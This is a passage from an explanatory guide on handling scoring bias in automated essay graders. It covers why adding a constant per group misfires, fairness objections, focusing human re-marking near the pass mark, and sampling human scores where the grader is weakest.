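If a grader marks one group too low, a department could add a constant to that group's marks. This may correct the group's average but leave individual marks wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 second-language writers each lose five marks because of unusual phrasing, and the other 40 lose nothing. The average loss is three marks, but adding three to all 100 marks leaves the 60 writers two marks short and gives the other 40 three too many. A student outside the group who writes in the same way still loses all five marks.

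Part of the gap the department measured between groups may also reflect better work, in which case removing the whole gap creates a bias in the other direction. Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they corrected for length. In a second task, where longer answers tended to be better, the share of the two best answers that the ranking recovered fell from 0.58 to 0.52 after the correction. They therefore use a small set of trusted judgements to decide whether to correct.

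The fairness objection would remain even if the measurement were perfect. Two students could hand in identical essays and receive different marks because of their first language or race. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans adjusting the results of employment tests by race, sex or national origin. That law doesn't cover university essays, but the same objection applies to them.

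Leaving the marks alone keeps the bias in them. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) argues that scoring bias against a group weakens the case for using a test's scores, however good the other evidence is. A department that finds such a bias can look for the feature that causes it and retrain the grader, or stop using the grader for the affected criterion. These remedies apply the same rule to every student and don't require staff to know which group each student belongs to. Until one of them works, people should mark the affected work.

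### Where human review adds most

Re-marking is most likely to change a result when the mark is close to the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and the corrected marks have errors with a standard deviation of 8.

| Corrected mark | Chance that the student should have failed |
|---:|---:|
| 52 | 40% |
| 54 | 31% |
| 58 | 16% |
| 66 | 2% |

Re-marking essays between 42 and 58 would catch most of the wrong results. This saves less work with a weak grader. An error of 160 points around a pass mark of 600 would mean re-marking everything from 440 to 760, which could be most of the cohort.

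People should also check more of the work that the grader judges poorly. Kim gives an example with two equally large kinds of work, for which *r*² is 0.8 and 0.3. The best plan takes 33 human scores from the first kind and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Sampling both equally would take about 101, so the best plan needs only slightly fewer scores, but it collects more of them where errors are more common.

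Carefully choosing which answers humans review can improve the marks. In *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021) had humans score a selected 30% of answers. This raised accuracy by an average of 19.8% and QWK by 25.6%, though the systems they tested predate today's language models.

One reviewer may not be enough for the work that is hardest to mark. Habibullah and colleagues' fine-tuned models made most of their largest errors on students about whom the two human markers also disagreed. A second human opinion is more useful for such work than for essays that are easy to mark.

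Staff shouldn't estimate an offset from these reviewed essays alone, because essays near the pass mark or with unusual features don't represent the cohort. They can re-mark a separate random sample to estimate it. Or they can record each essay's chance of selection and give more weight to the kinds they sampled less often, as Kim's method does.
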